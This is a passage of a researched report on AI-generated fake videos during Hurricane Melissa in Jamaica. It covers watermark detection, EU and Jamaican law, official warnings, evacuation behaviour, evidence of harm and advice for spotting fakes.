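OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that the product was using a lot of computing power during a shortage. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and the company set 24 September as the end date for developers' access. Anyone can still repost previously downloaded Sora videos during the next storm.

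Checking for Google's watermark is now much easier. Google announced image checks for everyone on 20 November 2025, about three weeks after Melissa (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Video checks followed in December, limited to files of up to 90 seconds and roughly ten a day. In early October 2026, Google opened the SynthID Detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises watermarked content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon.

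A viewer who came across the half-million-view Melissa clip today could therefore upload it and probably get an answer. But OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio that July, long after people had made the Sora clips of Melissa. OpenAI says its public checker covers images, audio files and PDFs, but not video. Neither tool is likely to help with an old Sora clip if someone has cropped out its logo and stripped its credentials.

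The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did. As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the Act. It also cites its commitments under a European code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content.

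The law's disclosure duty would have covered only some of the Melissa fakes, because it exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It might cover an account run for profit, but it would not cover someone who made a shark video as a joke. The Act also does not directly oblige platforms to show viewers the marks that AI companies add. It does not apply in Jamaica, so viewers there would benefit only if companies marked their output the same way everywhere and platforms displayed the marks.

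## Official warnings and the evidence of harm

Jamaican officials began warning about false information four days before Melissa made landfall, at first about forecasts rather than videos. On 24 October Matthew Samuda, the minister for water, environment and climate change, told a press briefing that people were sharing forecasts that did not match the Meteorological Service's. He asked journalists to help spread the official ones, according to Jamaica Stock Exchange's *Minister Samuda Cautions Against Tropical Storm Misinformation* (2025), a repost of a government article. A day later the electricity company, JPS (2025), denied that it would switch off the power at 1:30 that afternoon.

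Ministers held a joint briefing on 27 October to give "correct information". Dana Morris Dixon spoke there about fake videos in her WhatsApp groups and asked people to "please listen to the official channels", The Standard reported. She did not mention AI in the quoted remarks, so she may also have meant recycled footage.

Desmond McKenzie, the local government minister, also issued a denial that day. He had received a message claiming that emergency shelters charged a fee, and called it "nonsense" in Our Today's *Shelters are free and available to all* (2025). In the Ministry of Local Government's *Minister of Local Government Confirms That Hurricane Shelters Are Safe Spaces* (2025), he responded to press reports that people feared for their safety in the shelters by promising police patrols and separate housing for men and women.

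After the storm, concern shifted to donation scams. The Jamaica Observer's *Gov’t launches relief website to support recovery efforts* (2025) describes the government's new website for verified updates and donations. Imitations soon appeared, and the Jamaica Cyber Incident Response Team, the government's cybersecurity unit, listed eight suspicious web addresses in the Office of the Prime Minister's *Jamaica Cyber Incident Response Team Issues Urgent Warning*. Two closely copied the official address but left out dots. The alert was about fake donation sites and did not mention AI video. Of the three main warnings, only Morris Dixon's concerned fake videos.

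On 10 November UNESCO's Caribbean office, Jamaica's broadcasting regulator and other partners launched a fact-checking service called Truth Yard. The University of the West Indies' *UNESCO Launches Truth Yard Fact-Checking Platform in Jamaica* lists AI-generated content, fake donation drives and unverified reports of security incidents among the reasons for the launch. A team in Kingston was to monitor social media and broadcasts, check claims with the authorities and pass the results to journalists.

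### Law and policy since the storm

Jamaica has tightened its cybercrime law since Melissa, but a parliamentary committee started on the changes in about 2021 and reported in 2023, a senator recalled in Our Today's *There should be no delay in legislating on the Cybercrimes Amendment Bill* (2026). The government brought the bill to Parliament in January 2026. It covers online fraud, the protection of children and the tools that criminals use. Its only provision specifically about AI deals with sharing AI-generated intimate images without consent, according to Williams's *Cybercrime crackdown* (2026). The Senate passed the bill on 1 May, according to the Jamaica Stock Exchange's *Senator Passes Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act* (2026).

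The Opposition had complained that the bill did not expressly mention AI, deepfakes or manipulated videos. Andrew Wheatley, the science and technology minister, replied in Our Today's *House passes legislation to strengthen cybercrime framework* (2026) that the law was deliberately neutral about technology. Prosecutors have to show that somebody committed an offence such as fraud, whatever tool they used. On that reading, a fake video of a minister asking for donations could well be a crime, but a video of sharks in a hotel pool probably isn't, even if it fools many people.

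In August 2026 Jamaica had no separate AI law or AI regulator, according to a UNESCO assessment cited in Jamaica Gleaner's *New AI platform launches as Ja prepares public debate on AI rules* (2026). The chairman of the national AI task force promised a consultation website by 11 September. Two months later, Jamaica Gleaner's *AI debate, transparency* (2026) was still urging the task force to hold public hearings and the minister to put a white paper before Parliament. Plans for AI facilities on the island, not fake videos, prompted the editorial.

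### Were warnings drowned out?

Social media feeds have limited room, and platforms tend to fill them with whatever holds attention, so a fake video can displace an official alert. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* describes this as having already happened, and AFP wrote that the fakes were diverting attention from safety information. Neither gives an example of someone who missed a warning because of the fakes.

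A study by a researcher named Bourne, reported by the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), comes closest to measuring the problem. Bourne's team analysed 1,200 posts from 28 to 31 October on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and WhatsApp. Of these, 53.5% gave verified information in line with official sources, 23.8% made unverified claims, 16.5% were false without any intent to deceive, and 6.2% were deliberately false. Accurate posts outnumbered false ones by more than two to one, which suggests that official information remained visible. But the study left out TikTok, where AFP found most of the AI-generated clips, and it counted posts rather than views. It also did not separate AI-generated material from other false claims.

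Jamaicans who stayed at home had generally heard the warnings. Roy Brown, a plumber interviewed for Arab News' *‘Not our first hurricane’* (2025), knew what officials were saying but said he would not move "even if it's Category 6".

### Did the fakes make the storm look harmless?

The clips of Jamaicans partying and jet-skiing could also have done harm by making the danger seem small. Any such effect should have shown up in the evacuation, which did go badly. On 26 October a bus waited for nearly two hours in Port Royal, a low-lying fishing town at the mouth of Kingston's harbour, and one woman got on. Only ten people left on a bus from Old Harbour Bay, and residents of Flagaman, on the coast of St Elizabeth, refused to board. Jamaica Gleaner's *Few leaving flood-prone Port Royal, other areas as Hurricane Melissa Looms* (2025) reported that residents had "once again ignored" attempts to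 move them, so their reluctance to evacuate predated Sora.

Jamaica Gleaner's *Almost 6,000 Jamaicans now in shelters* (2025) reported that about 6,000 people were in shelters by the morning of landfall, while the government expected the storm to displace more than 50,000. St Elizabeth, where officials expected the worst, had 289 people in 26 shelters, the Jamaica Observer reported. These counts are rough, since the parish figures in the same article add up to only about 4,700. Jamaica Gleaner's *Over 25,000 Jamaicans in emergency shelters due to Melissa* (2025) reported that the total had passed 25,000 a day later. Many of the new arrivals had presumably lost a roof or been flooded out.

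The residents AFP interviewed for the Arab News article gave ordinary reasons for staying. Brown had stayed put through every hurricane since Gilbert in 1988 and believed that God would decide when he died. He and a fisherwoman, Jennifer Ramdial, had heard that the government's shelters were in poor condition. A chef in Kingston wanted to be with his family if the worst happened.

Tafari-Ama (2025), in *Surviving the trauma of Hurricane Melissa*, adds that some people had no means of going anywhere else. She stayed home herself, trusting a wall she had built after an earlier hurricane. People also had reason to doubt the shelters, because the storm destroyed some of them, including one at a church in Montego Bay.

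Some people in St Elizabeth did want to leave, but they phoned for transport on the morning of 28 October, after the authorities had suspended the evacuation system because the hurricane was so close. Better information might have made them call sooner, but by then they had no transport.

None of the people in these accounts mentioned a video, but the reporters may not have asked, and people often do not know what influenced them. Still, experience of past storms, distrust of shelters and lack of transport explain most of what happened. The rumour about shelter fees was also a more direct reason to stay home than any of the shark clips.

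### Exaggerated damage and doubted footage

Most of the fakes made the storm look worse than it was at the time. Someone in Kingston who saw a video of the city's airport in ruins while only light rain fell outside might have concluded that the official warnings were exaggerated too. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Fake footage of damage could also send help to the wrong place or keep it away. The fake airport video is a good test of this because relief depended on the airport, but no account of the relief effort mentions the video delaying a flight. Airlines and aid agencies could check the runway's condition with the airport's operator.

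The effect on families abroad was probably more personal. With the phone networks down, a relative in Toronto or London could not easily ask whether somebody was safe. Viewers wrote prayers under some of the clips, which shows that they were distressed about people who did not exist. This distress is among the better-documented effects of the fakes, although it is unclear from the comments where the viewers lived.

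The Weather Network reported that the spread of AI fakes also appeared to have left people questioning genuine video of Melissa. The US Air Force's Hurricane Hunters, crews who fly research planes into storms, had published the video. The confusion is understandable, because the fake view of the eye that Full Fact checked was circulating in the same days as genuine ones.

Legal scholars call a related problem the "liar's dividend". Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, explains that once people know fakes exist, they find it easier to reject real evidence they dislike, or they hesitate over a genuine warning. The Hurricane Hunters case supports only the mildest version of this, because the viewers who doubted a spectacular video may still have believed the forecast.

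### The cost to officials, newsrooms and donors

Denying false claims took up time in official briefings. Before landfall, Jamaican ministers and the power company had to respond to false forecasts, a fake shutdown notice, a made-up shelter fee and the WhatsApp videos. During the relief effort, on 9 November, the labour ministry had to explain that nobody needed identification to collect a food package, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Gov’t dismisses rumours of ID requirement for hurricane relief* (2025). The ministry thought people had confused the packages with the separate damage assessments, which did require documents. Fake videos were a small part of this work, and nobody has recorded how long any of it took.

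The Miami Herald reported the clearest documented error by a newsroom, the New Zealand Herald's use of the fake picture of Black River Hospital. Fact-checkers at Eurovision News Spotlight had warned that busy editors might fall for fakes because they wanted pictures from a place that reporters could not easily reach. The mistake misled readers far from Jamaica about a hospital that the storm really had damaged, but no one has reported that it affected a patient or a rescue. The fake was a still picture, which people could make with AI well before Sora 2.

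Fraud is the most obvious way that false content could cause losses. Wheatley told a briefing on 30 October that the number of suspicious donation sites had risen from 8 to 28 since the previous night, according to Caribbean National Weekly's *Government Warns of Fake Hurricane Relief Scams and Websites Targeting Donors*. Many of these sites may never have taken any money. The cyber team described the first eight as still under construction, and neither its alert nor the coverage of Wheatley's briefing identifies a donor who lost money.

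AI video could make such fraud more convincing. In December 2025 the Jamaica Observer described how a deepfake of a government minister, forwarded on WhatsApp, might direct people to a bogus recovery account. It cited a police warning from earlier that year as proof that Jamaica had already seen such scams. The shark and party clips contained no requests for money, so they are a different problem from the one the cyber team was fighting.

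### The prediction that fakes will cost lives

Amy McGovern, a meteorology professor at the University of Oklahoma, made the most serious claim about the Melissa videos. Before landfall, she told AFP that fake content undermines the government's message to prepare, and that "eventually such fake content will lead to loss of life and property". Her prediction was about fakes in general and had no deadline, so the events in Jamaica could not disprove it. So far, they do not support her prediction either. No official, journalist or fact-checker appears to have linked any of Jamaica's 45 deaths, or any refusal to evacuate, to a fake video. But nobody seems to have investigated this properly, so a few such cases could have gone unnoticed.

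The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI and sorts it into incidents and hazards. OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Spread Misinformation During Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* classes the case as an incident because of "realized harm". It concludes that harm occurred because misinformation "can lead to" people underestimating a storm, but gives no example of this happening. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to present it as the organisation's official view. Anyone counting AI disasters from such databases should not count this entry as independent evidence.

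Morris Dixon's remark about WhatsApp is one minister's impression and gives no numbers, but it is enough to show that fakes reached some people in Jamaica before the storm, when people were deciding whether to leave. The fakes probably reached few people in danger in the days after the storm, because it had cut most Jamaicans off. Some of the accounts that Elmas checked were also in Australia and New Zealand. Whether the fakes changed anyone's mind remains unknown.

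Research on false claims about other disasters helps identify which ones deserve the most concern. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) extracted 914 false claims from Reddit posts about two US hurricanes of 2024, Helene and Milton, and 557 from posts about the 2025 California wildfires. Annotators graded a sample of 600 on how likely people are to believe each claim and how much damage would follow if they did. The false claim that nobody organises the naming of hurricanes would score low on both. The false claim that the US government's $750 emergency payment is a loan is far worse, because it sounds reasonable and could stop a survivor from applying.

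Under this method, the Jamaican rumours about shelter fees and identification would probably rank above the shark videos, because the rumours were easy to believe and gave people a reason not to seek help. However, the grades are judgements about possible consequences; the researchers did not observe what people did after reading a claim.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of AI fakes. It reviewed 112 fact-checks by Full Fact in which AI had played, or might have played, a role, and judged that 46 of the false items had a substantial potential for harm and 66 had little or none. Those 66 included 24 that too few people believed and 19 on subjects of no consequence. In a handful of cases, people believed the claim but lacked the means or motive to act on it, as would a viewer in Sydney who believed there were sharks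 in a Jamaican pool. Politics was the most common subject in the sample, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for hurricanes. The study also allows that repeated exposure to false material could do slower harm by giving people more reasons to distrust what they see, and Melissa's fakes could have the same effect.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that the danger lies in false claims about what to do. Beaty writes that AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views during a tsunami alert around the Pacific in July 2025. On the same evening Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled. The videos may have frightened people, but anyone on a beach who believed Grok had a reason to stay there. Such false claims do not need a video to spread. After the 2023 fires on Maui, rumours spread that the US disaster agency would seize the homes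 of people who applied for aid, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026).

### What the usual advice is worth

News outlets covering Melissa told readers to look closely for flaws, but this advice is quickly becoming outdated. The Weather Network passed on Canadian government guidance that AI-generated people often do not blink and speak in a monotone, but the man in one Melissa clip shouted convincingly in Jamaican dialect. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, told Chan and Sobhan that many of the old signs, such as missing fingers and unnatural movement, were disappearing. A viewer who looks for these signs and finds none may become more confident that a fake video is real.

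Checking the account that posted a video works better. Several of the accounts behind the Melissa fakes described themselves as AI creators or posted only about disasters. Athena Masson, the meteorology teacher, tells her students to look at an account's earlier posts and at the comments. Neither check helps much on WhatsApp, where a forwarded clip usually arrives without its original caption, comments or account.

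Masson also asks whether anyone could have filmed the scene. She argues that people were not posting clear, steady video with the power out and a Category 5 storm overhead. But her test, if applied too strictly, would also reject real footage from the few people who still had a connection. Checking the date of a post is safer and would have exposed many of the shark videos.

All of this assumes that people know such fakes exist. *Digital literacy needed to fight AI misinformation, says BCJ head* (Osbourne, 2026) reports that in a national survey of 1,072 Jamaicans by University of the West Indies researchers, only 30% had any familiarity with deepfakes and misinformation. Beaty recommends "prebunking", or showing people the common fakes before they encounter them. This suits hurricanes unusually well because fakes showing sharks reappear with every storm, and Jamaica had a week's notice.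 Beaty compares prebunking to inoculation but gives no trial from a real storm, so it is uncertain how well it would work in an evacuation.

Beaty's other proposals would require less of viewers. Platforms could put official alerts at the top of storm searches and make users click through a warning before they repost unverified material. On the day of landfall, an alert would have appeared above the old footage that briefly topped TikTok's results. Suspending payments for fast-spreading, unverified posts might do less, because most people who uploaded Melissa videos to TikTok probably earned little directly from the platform.

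Using official sources is the best advice for people in the storm's path, because they can decide whether to leave without first working out if a video is real. But the advice only works if people can reach and trust those sources. After landfall, many Jamaicans could not open a government website, and Janet Silvera reported for the Gleaner that a UNESCO representative credited community radio with countering misinformation and reassuring frightened listeners. Distrust was harder to overcome, as several people in Port Royal had heard the official advice to go to a shelter but did not believe the shelter would be fit to stay in.
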